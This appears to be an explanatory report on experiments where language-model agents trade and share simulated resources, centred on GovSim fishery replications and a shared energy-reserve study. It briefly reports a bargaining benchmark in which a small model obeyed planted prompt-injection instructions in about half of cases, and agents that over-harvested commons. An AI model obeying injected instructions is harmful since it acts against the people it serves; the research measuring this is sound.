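# Simulated marketplaces and commons populated by language-model agents: what the experiments found

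## What these experiments are and the terms they use

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Since 2024, economists and computer scientists have had groups of these models trade, bargain and share resources, and have recorded what happens to prices, profits and resource stocks. Most of these experiments are simulations in which the fish, restaurants and money exist only as numbers in a program, but a few have used real goods and paying customers. The method comes from experimental economics, which has used small artificial markets with human subjects since at least the early 1960s. Some of the newer studies repeat an old experiment with models in place of people.

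The practical reason for this research is that firms have begun to let language-model agents spend money. Walmart has launched a gateway through which assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can search its products and complete purchases, and customers will be able to set a spending limit or approve each transaction, according to The Indian Express (*Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*). Dealings between different firms' agents are rarer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, drew on talks with companies and found that few of them connect their agents to other agents on purpose, though consumers' own agents had started to use companies' customer services. The experiments are therefore somewhat ahead of practice, partly by design. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's paper on a simulated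 restaurant market, argues that nobody can safely test for manipulation or unfairness on a live platform.

### Agents, principals and scaffolds

In this literature, an agent is a language model running in a loop. Software gives the model a description of the situation, and the model writes an action, such as an offer of $12 for a bicycle. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop repeats. Reid and colleagues use this loop to distinguish an agent from a model that answers a single question. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Researchers say that agents "negotiate" or "collude", and Reid and colleagues explain that such words describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects and do not imply understanding or intent.

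The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets the format of its messages and the order of turns. Some writers divide this into a "harness" and a "scaffold", but this report uses "scaffold" for all of it. The scaffold can affect results as much as the model does. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks in two scaffolds, ten times in each. The model solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in one with more features.

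A simulated market leaves more to the scaffold than a programming task does, because the program also decides who may speak to whom, who sees which offers and what counts as a deal. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the effect of these rules. He put four buyers and four sellers into a market, told each one privately what a unit was worth to it or cost it, and changed only the rules of exchange between conditions. When everybody submitted a sealed bid and the program matched the highest bids to the lowest asks, the agents realised 88.6% of the possible gains from trade. When the program paired buyers and sellers at random and let each side make one proposal, they realised 56.4%. The differences were larger for single models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100% under sealed bids and 35.2% in a continuous double auction, where agents arrive in turn and each may accept a standing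 offer, post one of its own or pass. A researcher who used only one of these markets would have judged the same model an excellent trader or a poor one, depending on the market.

Results like this raise the question of construct validity, which is whether an experiment measures what it is claimed to measure. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) applies the idea to simulated commerce, where the environment helps produce behaviour that researchers then attribute to the agent. This problem grows with the number of agents, because each agent reads the others' messages. For example, one odd offer in the first round changes the history that every agent sees in the second.

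### Games, simulated markets and field trials

The experiments fall into three kinds according to how much in them is real.

In a game such as GovSim, where agents share a fishery, everything is simulated, including the payoffs. A game has few rules, so the experimenter can change one, run the game again and see what difference it made. But a game lacks realistic detail, such as rules that agents have to work out for themselves or a customer who changes his mind. The same textbook dilemma may also appear many times in a model's training data.

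A simulated market is richer, with catalogues, search pages and messages between buyers and sellers, but the experimenter still knows what every item is worth to everyone. This idea comes from the theory of "induced value", which the economist Vernon Smith set out in *Experimental economics* (1976). The experimenter assigns each buyer a value for the good and pays out the difference between that value and the price, so that a person with no interest in the good has a reason to trade as if it were worth that much. Because the experimenter sets all the values and costs, she can calculate the best possible result and score the market against it. Language models are given their values in a prompt and receive no payment. Chupilkin lists the lack of monetary incentives among the limits of his study. A low score can therefore mean that a model trades badly, or that it was not pursuing the assigned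 profit very hard.

Field trials put agents in charge of real goods, money or customers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude run a small shop in its office (Project Vend), and in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) agents haggled over employees' second-hand belongings. The people in these trials have real preferences and can behave in ways that no designer would have scripted. But experimenters don't know how much a used snowboard is worth to its buyer, so they can't measure how far the market fell short of the best outcome. They have only prices, sales and survey responses.

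These kinds of experiment overlap. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, proposed six criteria for judging how close an experiment is to the field: the participants, the information they bring, the goods, the task or trading rules, the stakes, and the surroundings. Project Deal is close to the field in its goods but less so in its participants and stakes, because the traders were volunteers from one company and each started with $100 of the company's money. They also knew that they were in a study, which may have changed how they acted. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, uses "natural field experiment" only for studies whose subjects go about their usual activities unaware of any research, and argues that researchers need both these and laboratory experiments. Researchers can enforce the conditions for isolating a cause in the laboratory and use a natural field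 experiment to measure the effect in a working market. An office trial with colleagues, such as Project Deal, falls between the two.

### Commons, surplus and welfare

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a stock that anyone in a group can draw on, and whatever one member takes is unavailable to the others. For example, suppose four fishers share a pond of 60 fish, and the fish left at the end of each month increase by half. If the fishers together take 20, the remaining 40 grow back to 60. Twenty is the sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest that still lets the stock return to its present level. If each fisher takes eight instead of five, 28 fish remain and grow to 42, and the threshold drops to 14. Another month at eight each leaves ten fish, which grow to 15. Each fisher catches more in the first month by taking eight, whatever the others do, but if all four keep taking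 eight, their total catch in the third month can be at most 15 instead of 20.

The basic quantity in markets is surplus, which is what a party gains from a trade. If a buyer values a lamp at 20, the seller's cost is 8, and they agree on a price of 12, the buyer's surplus is 20 − 12 = 8 and the seller's is 12 − 8 = 4. Welfare is the sum of the two, 12. At a price of 15, the buyer's surplus falls to 5 and the seller's rises to 7, but welfare is still 12.

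So as long as the trade goes through, the price only determines how the buyer and seller split the gain. Welfare falls when the two fail to agree, which loses the whole gain of 12, or when the lamp goes to someone who values it at 14 instead of the person who values it at 20. In Chupilkin's random pairs, the completed trades had prices closer to the theoretical level than under any other rule, yet those markets lost the most welfare because so many worthwhile trades never took place.

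Magentic Marketplace is a two-sided market, where a platform brings together many buyers and many sellers. Its main measure is consumer welfare, which adds up only the buyers' gains, whereas some other studies use "welfare" for the combined total. On Magentic Marketplace's measure, the increase in the lamp's price from 12 to 15 is a loss of 3.

### Benchmarks, repeated runs and dates

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a market that Smith had run with people and described in a 1962 paper, so its results can be compared with both the best achievable result and a human one. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per round, with private price limits running from $0.75 to $3.25. In theory, six trades should take place per round at about $2.00, for a maximum combined gain of $7.50. Markets of GPT-5.4 mini agents achieved 79%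 of that maximum in the first round and 91% in the fifth. Markets of the larger GPT-5.4 never passed 67%, mostly because the agents kept improving their offers by a cent instead of closing trades. The spread of prices around $2.00 was 3.5% in the last round of Smith's session and 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, the best of the models. However, the human figures seem to come from a single session, since the trade counts are whole numbers, while the model figures are averages of ten.

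A third benchmark is random choice. Microsoft compares its buying agents with a rule that picks at random among the restaurants that serve the right dishes, and with one that picks the cheapest. If most of the available restaurants are suitable, a random pick also scores well, so an agent that reaches 70% of the optimum may be doing little better than chance.

Results also vary by chance, because a language model usually draws each next word from a range of likely ones, and the same prompt can lead to different replies. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs, depending on the combination of model, scaffold and settings. Setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then led to different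 solutions. Fixing a random seed, the number that starts a program's random draws, may not help either. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), a simulated trading study, the recorded seeds fixed the starting conditions and the order of moves but not what the models wrote.

Some measures vary more than others between runs of the same test. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a bargaining test, ran the small model Qwen3.5-9B three times. Its overall success rate was 30, 30 and 29%. It obeyed instructions planted in the material it read, an attack known as prompt injection, in 57, 46 and 47% of cases. The second rate varied more because it was calculated from fewer cases.

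Those tests average over many separate tasks, but the deals in a market depend on each other. A market of a hundred agents is therefore one observation, not a hundred. To get more observations, an experiment has to repeat the whole run, meaning one complete play from start to finish. If a simulated fishery collapses half the time, a single run will show either a collapse or a survival, and either will look like a finding. Five runs would all end in collapse only about 3% of the time (one in 32), so five collapses out of five would be stronger evidence than a single collapse that the fishery usually collapses. Struski and colleagues and Chupilkin both ran ten markets per condition. Anthropic ran Project Deal four times in parallel, and only one of those runs counted for the actual exchange of goods. An experiment with a real shop can't repeat the same month.

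Ten runs of one design also can't show whether a different design would give the same result. The same is true of experiments with people. List describes a study that randomly assigned thousands of participants to several research designs to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results differed between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error.

Every figure applies to a particular model at a particular date. Chupilkin warns that providers may change their models, so an exact rerun can give different numbers. Struski and colleagues report dated versions where they can, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. Anthropic ran Project Deal in December 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5 as its strongest model, and was calling it its "then-frontier model" when it published the results in April 2026. Microsoft's restaurant results come from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and other models of that period. Newer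 or larger models may not have fixed the problems these experiments found. GPT-5.4 traded worse than a smaller model in the same family, so each new model has to be tested by running the market again.

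## A shared fishery: GovSim and its replications

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is a game in which five language-model agents share a natural resource and decide each month how much of it to take. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built it to find out whether such agents can sustain a commons when nobody is in charge. Their paper, *Cooperate or Collapse*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and three other groups have since repeated parts of the work. The scores are out of date, since the best model in the study was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. But researchers still use the game, and the replications change how to interpret the original results.

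### How the game works

GovSim comes in three versions, with different stories but identical numbers. In the fishery, the agents are fishermen on a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. In the pasture, they are shepherds who send flocks to 100 hectares of common grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution version, they own factories on a river, and every pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water.

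All five agents run on the same model and receive the same rules. Each plays a fisherman (John, Kate, Jack, Emma or Luke) who earns $1,000 per tonne of fish and aims to make as much money as possible in the long run. The rules explain how the fish reproduce and give a worked example, but they don't give the number of months or the point at which the lake dies.

At the start of each month, each of the five agents privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tonnes, and the program carries out the choices simultaneously. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one tonne at a time, at random, until none is left. The agents then meet in a group chat, where a scripted "mayor" reads out what each of them caught. They can propose limits, complain or make promises, but the program doesn't enforce promises. Each agent writes down what it wants to remember for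 next month. The remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If the stock drops below 5 tonnes, it collapses and nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts at most 12 months.

Because the stock doubles, the sustainability threshold is always half of what is in the lake. With 100 tonnes, that is 50, or ten for each fisher. If each takes 12 instead, they remove 60 tonnes, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. In the second month they take another 60, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third month they ask for 60 again and empty the lake. By then they have caught an average of 32 tonnes each, while taking ten a month for a year would have given each of them 120.

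Catching ten tonnes each also leaves no room for mistakes. If one fisher takes 11 in the first month, 49 tonnes remain and grow to 98. If everyone keeps to ten after that, the shortfall doubles every month (2 tonnes, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so the lake holds only 36 tonnes in the seventh month and the fishers empty it. A group therefore has to notice a slip and cut back, or fish a little below the threshold from the start. Piatti and colleagues print a conversation in which a GPT-4 agent suggests a joint limit of 40 tonnes just after the group has caught 49.

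As in any commons, a fisher gains in the short run by taking more. Taking one extra tonne from a full lake lowers next month's stock by two tonnes, but if the five fishers share that loss equally, the one who took the extra tonne loses only 0.4 tonnes.

### The six measures

Piatti and colleagues score the runs on four measures. Survival time is the number of months before the stock collapses, up to 12. Survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. Gain is the total catch per agent, at most 120 tonnes, and efficiency is the group's catch as a percentage of the 600 tonnes it could have taken by fishing at the threshold all year.

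Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient (a standard index of inequality), written as a percentage. It is 100 when all five agents catch the same amount and 20 when one agent catches everything. Over-usage is the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold. The formula in *Cooperate or Collapse* compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group, but only a per-person threshold makes sense there, and the prompts use one.

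Even a group that caught nothing would have a perfect survival rate, so the measure doesn't show how well a group used the lake. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both kept the lake going for 12 months in every run, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 109 tonnes each and GPT-4o's only 71. GPT-4o's agents each took about six tonnes a month, when ten would have been safe.

### What the models of 2024 did

Most models emptied the resource almost immediately. Of the 16 models whose results Piatti and colleagues list, 11 never lasted the full 12 months in any version of the game. A typical row in their tables shows a survival time of one month, a gain of 20 tonnes per agent and an efficiency of 16.7%, the result of five agents splitting all 100 tonnes at the first harvest.

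The other five models did better, but not in every version. This table gives the number of runs in which the resource lasted 12 months, worked out from the survival rates that Piatti and colleagues report.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 (46.7%) |
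| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 (20.0%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

The study's best-known result is that the highest survival rate was below 54%. That rate belongs to GPT-4o, which survived in eight of 15 runs, with a perfect score on the lake and poor scores on the pasture and the river. The top three models had eight, seven and six survivals, which are too close to rank them.

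The differences between versions are harder to explain, since the arithmetic is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because there are only the fish to track, whereas a shepherd has to think about both sheep and grass. Claude-3 Opus doesn't fit this explanation very well, since it managed the pasture at least as well as the lake but failed every pollution run. With five runs per model in each version, a difference of one run means nothing. But GPT-4-turbo succeeded in all five runs on the lake and none on the pasture, which is too large a gap to be luck, although different wording of the pasture rules might have closed it.

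The scores measure how far the models fell short of the best possible play. Piatti and colleagues did not run the game with people, so we can't tell from the scores whether five human strangers would have done better under the same rules.

### Taking away the chat, and adding a greedy newcomer

To see what had kept the successful groups going, Piatti and colleagues first removed the group chat and reran the four models whose survival rate was above 10%. Over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points, from roughly a quarter of all catches to nearly half. The paper's abstract calls successful communication critical for cooperation, but average survival time fell by only one month, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.109). On the lake, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo lasted all 12 months without the chat, and Qwen-110B lasted longer without it than with it. On the river, however, removing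 the chat cut GPT-4o's survival time from 9.2 months to 2.4.

When the agents could talk, on average 54% of their messages were negotiation (persuading, seeking agreement or disagreeing), 45% shared information or proposed solutions, and about 1% made excuses or punished someone. These shares are approximate because GPT-4-turbo classified the messages. One author labelled 100 of them by hand and agreed with its finer categories 72% of the time.

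The newcomer experiment tests whether an established group can cope with a new member who ignores its habits. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months, and then a fifth joined with instructions to make money, break rules if necessary and not care whether any fish were left. Across the fishery, pasture and pollution versions, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, the average gain from 66 tonnes to 35, and equality from 94 to 72. The fishery groups survived every time, while the pasture and pollution groups collapsed every time. In one surviving fishery, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and reduced it after a few messages from the others, which apparently persuaded it to give up the goal in its prompt.

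### The universalization hint

The most helpful change was adding one sentence to each agent's memory. It warned that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the program updated every month from the current state of the lake. Piatti and colleagues based the warning on universalization, an idea from moral philosophy, usually associated with Kant, that you should judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

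Survival time rose by four months on average, gain by 29 tonnes per agent, and efficiency by 24 percentage points. Piatti and colleagues left out Claude-3 Opus because of its cost. On the lake, Claude-3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B went from no surviving runs to five out of five. GPT-4o reached five out of five in all three versions. But Llama-3-70B still emptied the pasture in the first month of every run.

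This experiment is hard to interpret because the sentence contains both a moral idea and a number. An agent that reads "more than 10 tonnes" no longer has to work out the threshold, and if the stock falls, it gets a new safe number the following month. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tried to separate the two. They confirmed that the sentence improves results but found that most of the improvement came from the number. When they tried other kinds of social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

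van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tested versions of the hint at different levels of abstraction, along with a "veil of ignorance" prompt, based on the idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in the group. Older models benefited a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. The hint therefore probably supplied a calculation that newer models are more likely to do themselves.

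Universalizing may still be useful. *Kant-Q* (2026) applies the idea to simple programs that use no language and learn by trial and error on a copy of the fishery. Learners that each chose their own catch kept the lake going for 12 months and averaged 113 tonnes, but they shared the fish unequally (an equality score of 70) and over-used the lake in 16% of cases. A learner that had to choose one action for all five agents took the full 120 tonnes for each. Unlike the language models, these programs practised before their scores counted, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models' ability. But the results suggest that asking "what if we all did this?" can lead to the right answer when an agent works through the consequences.

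### Why the stocks collapsed

Piatti and colleagues think most models let the fishery collapse because they can't work out how greedy catches will affect the group over time. If they are right, preventing collapse means improving the models' forecasts rather than making the models care more about the other fishers.

The rules of the game give this diagnosis some support. Each agent has instructions to maximise its long-run income. An agent that helps empty the lake in the first month earns about $20,000 instead of $120,000, so even a perfectly selfish one has reason to avoid doing so.

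For more direct evidence, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four kinds of written problem outside the game, 150 of each. In one kind, the model had to calculate next month's stock after a given catch. In another, it was told how much was in the lake and had to choose how much to take, with any sustainable amount counted as correct. In the other two, it had to find the largest catch per person that would keep the stock steady. For one of these it was told to assume that everyone catches the same amount, and for the other it had to work that out itself.

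Models that scored well on these problems also lasted longer in the game. In linear fits, scores on predicting the stock explained 69% of the variance in survival time (R² = 0.69). The figures were 76% and 82% for the two threshold problems and 92% for choosing a catch.

I would expect correlations like these even if the diagnosis were wrong.

Stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so survival time might also correlate with scores on problems unrelated to fishing. Choosing a catch in a written problem is nearly the same task as making the first move of the game, so the figure of 0.92 partly reflects the similarity between the two tasks.

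The scores of individual models show that some could calculate the sustainable limit but rarely did so, or rarely acted on it, unless asked for it. On the fishery problems, Llama-3-70B found the right limit every time when told that all the fishers catch the same amount, and 76% of the time otherwise. But when simply asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time, and its agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Claude-3 Opus found the limit for the river at least 99% of the time, but it chose a sustainable amount in only 10% of cases and failed all its pollution runs in the first month.

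Distrust is another possible explanation. The first harvest takes place before the agents can communicate, and an agent that expects the others to empty the lake has a good reason to take its share while it can. The written problems can't distinguish an agent that overlooks the consequences of overfishing from one that foresees them but expects the others to overfish anyway. Later researchers tested the diagnosis differently, using a shared energy reserve.

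### Does it take a large model?

Piatti and colleagues concluded that only the largest and most powerful models ever sustain the resource. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery with eight of the original models, running each three times, and each succeeded or failed as it had before. GPT-4o again lasted 12 months and under-fished, gaining 71.3 tonnes compared with 71.4 in the original. DeepSeek-V3, a large, then-new model, caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tonnes.

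Some results differed between the replication and the original study. With the universalization hint, Llama-3-8B survived all three runs in the replication but only one of five in the original. Over-usage differed most. For Llama-3-70B without the hint, it was 100% in the replication and 39% in the original, even though the fishery collapsed within two months in both. Small differences in over-usage between papers therefore mean little.

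The two replications in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* added reasoning models, which their developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Van Erven and colleagues reproduced the original finding that larger models do better. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers) also did better than comparable models without this training, but used more computing. Silverio and colleagues rejected the claim about size, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), sustained the resource, while Llama-3-70B, with five times as many, had emptied the lake in the first month.

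So model size was a fair guide to performance in early 2024, but not for long. The result also fits the original diagnosis fairly well, since training a model to reason for longer improved its play without training it to be kinder to other fishers. This isn't proof, because a distilled model also differs from its predecessors in other ways.

Results can depend heavily on the prompt. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, took 20 tonnes each in the first month, which was all the fish in the lake. When the prompt included the universalization hint, they took ten tonnes each per month for 12 months and scored 100% on efficiency and equality.

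### Mixed groups and a house full of rubbish

In the original benchmark, all five agents run on the same model, which is unlikely to resemble a real commons, so Curvo and colleagues tested groups with mixed models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it over-fished in the first month, then agreed when the others proposed a limit of ten tonnes. The lake lasted 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake survived in only one run in three. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, it usually collapsed after the first harvest, before the others could persuade them to fish less.

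Curvo and colleagues conclude that stronger models can influence weaker ones, and the agents' conversations support that. But groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini still collapsed after 3.7 months on average, even though groups of only GPT-4-turbo never collapsed. The agents also harvest before they talk, so a persuasive agent can influence the others only if enough fish survive the first month. If they talked first, a group with three careless members might last.

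Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the game, in which the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it became unlivable. They report that the mathematics stayed the same, but nearly every model succeeded. Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, which had all emptied the lake within two months, kept the house habitable for 12 months. Curvo and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The agents also talked about taking turns with the rubbish, which they never did with the fish, and the researchers suspect that the models learned this from the way people write about household chores.

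A simpler explanation may be that a model which tends to name large numbers will take too many fish from the lake but do plenty of cleaning in the house. Either way, a GovSim score is not a general measure of how cooperative a model is, since changing the story can move the same model's survival time from one month to 12.

### Runs with newer models

No published study appears to have run the original game with the flagship models of 2025 or 2026. Researchers have kept using GovSim, but mostly with smaller or older models and their own rules, so survival rates from these different set-ups shouldn't be ranked together. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to study how relationships between agents affect their play. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removed the group chat, so agents could coordinate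 only by watching each other's past catches.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Five agents fish for 12 rounds in a lake that also holds 100 units and doubles each round. But each agent needs seven units a round to survive. An agent that falls short has to draw on its savings, and when those run out it leaves the game permanently. The lake can supply 50 units a round and the five agents need only 35, so there is enough for everyone.

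Even so, only 72.5% of the 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds, and only 52.5% did so without any agent starving. These figures average over eight models, so they don't show how well the best model did. They also aren't comparable to GPT-4o's 53.3%, because the rules are different and GPT-4o's figure includes the pasture and the river. But they show that over-fishing didn't end with the 2024 models.

Rehm mainly wanted to know whether agents could govern themselves. In one of the two conditions in his main comparison, they could propose laws written as short computer programs, vote on them and then live under them. A law might cap catches or move savings from one agent to another. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs without starvation was 75.0% with lawmaking and 52.5% without it. The evidence for a benefit is suggestive at best, because the difference is no longer statistically significant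 once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. When he shrank the lake until it could no longer feed all five agents, the laws made almost no difference. The share was 2.5% with them and zero without them.

The agents in Rehm's lake could write their own rules, while those in the original GovSim can only talk. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that the GovSim agents also all have the same role and the same right to fish. No agent owns the lake, has the capacity to catch more fish than the others, or can fine them.

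## A shared energy reserve and larger populations: later commons experiments

Piatti and colleagues blamed the collapse of their simulated fisheries on poor forecasting, a cause of overuse that should disappear as models get better at reasoning. An agent that forecasts correctly may still take too much because it distrusts the others, or because its instructions and payoffs reward taking more. In the second case, better reasoning will lead it to take more. Later experiments with a shared battery, a public fund and populations of hundreds provide some evidence on miscalculation, distrust and incentives, although none was designed to compare all three.

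### Four households and one reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) puts four copies of one model in charge of four simulated households that share an energy reserve. By day each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus electricity, which it can keep in its own battery or give to the reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, including 3 kWh of flexible load that it can switch off. Its battery covers what it can, and it may ask the reserve for the rest. A household that stores its whole surplus and switches nothing off needs 2.75 kWh a night from the reserve, or 11 kWh for all four. If the households together ask for more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request and buys the shortfall from the grid at a high price. The paper calls these purchases "fallback" energy.

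The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Every day it refills by r × S × (1 − S/K), where S is the amount in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is a growth rate. The refill is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and largest at half capacity, where it equals rK/4. Heavy use also wears out the reserve, especially when it ends a night below 30% of its capacity.

For the main comparison, the researchers changed only r, which sets the largest possible daily refill. This maximum was 13.75 kWh in the abundance condition, 11 kWh in the next, and 10 and 9.17 kWh in the two scarcity conditions. The households need exactly 11 kWh a night, so they couldn't keep drawing that much in the scarcity conditions.

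In the harsher scarcity condition, drawing 11 kWh every night takes the reserve from 30 kWh to 28.2 after one round and 26.3 after two. The decline speeds up because a lower reserve refills less, and the reserve is empty in the tenth round (ignoring wear and the small charge in the batteries at the start). The households can prevent this if each switches off just half a kWh or so of its flexible load per night. Once the reserve is empty, the refill stops, and each household has to give up or buy 2.75 kWh every night.

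The researchers told each agent to maintain its own "operational continuity" for as long as the run lasted, which meant serving its essential load, limiting fallback and switched-off load, and keeping some charge in its battery. They warned the agents that drawing heavily would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but didn't tell them to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that a run lasted 24 rounds. Unlike the agents in GovSim, they had no memory of earlier rounds.

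### When the reserve ran out

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, running each model ten times in each of six conditions, for 180 runs in all. Their main measure is the "reserve gap", the average shortfall below half capacity at the end of each night. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half capacity, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty at the end of every night.

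| Largest daily refill (need: 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh (abundance) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh (exactly enough) | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 kWh (scarcity) | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh (higher scarcity) | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The change between the second and third rows is very unlikely to be due to chance. For each model, the gap was larger in all ten scarcity runs than in any of the ten runs with exactly enough refill, which would happen by luck about once in 185,000 times. The agents also left the reserve alone when they could meet their needs without depleting it, so whether they drain it depends on conditions.

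In the higher scarcity condition, 29 of the 30 runs emptied the reserve or came within half a kWh of doing so. On average this happened in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. Households used little fallback energy until then, and at least 93% of it came in the second half of the run. Compared with the condition where the refill was exactly enough, total fallback energy rose from 1.3 to 16.8 kWh for GPT, from 6.5 to 39.7 kWh for Gemini, and from 0.5 to 28.4 kWh for Grok. GPT's total is low partly because the run ended about four rounds after its reserve ran out.

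Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this over-appropriation "self-defeating" because the households that drained the reserve were the same ones that needed it later, unlike a factory whose pollution harms people downstream. The agents had instructions to protect their own supply over the whole run, but they made it worse. The damage was limited because a household's daily surplus of 7.25 kWh just covers its essential load of 7 kWh, so an empty reserve never had to interrupt essential service. In GovSim, by contrast, a collapse ended all income.

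### What a single controller could have done

To check whether scarcity had made the collapse inevitable, the researchers calculated a "social-planner" benchmark, the best path a single controller could achieve by choosing one policy for all four households. The policy fixes three fractions: the share of the surplus to contribute, the share of flexible load to switch off, and the share of the remaining need to request. The planner minimises the group's losses, counting a kWh of switched-off load as half as bad as a kWh of fallback. Each round counts 95% as much as the one before, and a full reserve has no value in itself.

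The planner kept the reserve gap at zero in all four conditions. It had the same refill rule and available actions as the agents, so the collapse was physically avoidable. Even a crude policy restricted to fixed fractions was enough to prevent it.

In a second benchmark, "open access", each household looks after only itself. The reserve gap also stayed at zero there, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. But the selfish households drained the reserve when the researchers lowered the weight on future service from 95% to 90% per round, which reduces the value of service ten rounds ahead from about 60% to 35% of today's. Their gaps in the two scarcity conditions were 0.356 and 0.582, almost the same as Grok's 0.355 and 0.576. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore describe the agents as behaving like impatient optimisers, though they don't claim to have measured impatience inside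 the models.

Impatience fits the models' behavior less well in another test, where the researchers made the reserve refill faster but raised demand in proportion. The models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72, while the impatient benchmark's was 0.193.

The models may also have failed because they didn't know the refill formula, which the planner did. Their prompt described the refill as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true while the reserve is more than half full, but below half the refill shrinks as the reserve empties. An agent that took this literally would expect a nearly empty reserve to refill fastest, and without a record of earlier days it couldn't discover the mistake. It did see the expected refill for the current day, so it could have noticed that four households like itself would need 11 kWh when only about 9 were coming in. But the planner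 benchmark doesn't show that an agent with this prompt could have found the sustainable path.

### More reasoning, and a public fund

If the agents had simply thought too little, more thinking should have helped. The researchers repeated the higher scarcity condition with the models set to high reasoning effort. Gemini's reserve gap improved from 0.455 to 0.102. The changes for GPT (0.394 to 0.463) and Grok (0.576 to 0.581) were not distinguishable from chance. Gemini's result supports miscalculation as part of the explanation. The other two results don't rule it out, because more thinking can't supply a refill rule that is missing from the prompt.

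Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning can also work against the group. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which players pay into a common fund instead of taking from a common stock. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven agents in one group, a contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Each round, the agents could also choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

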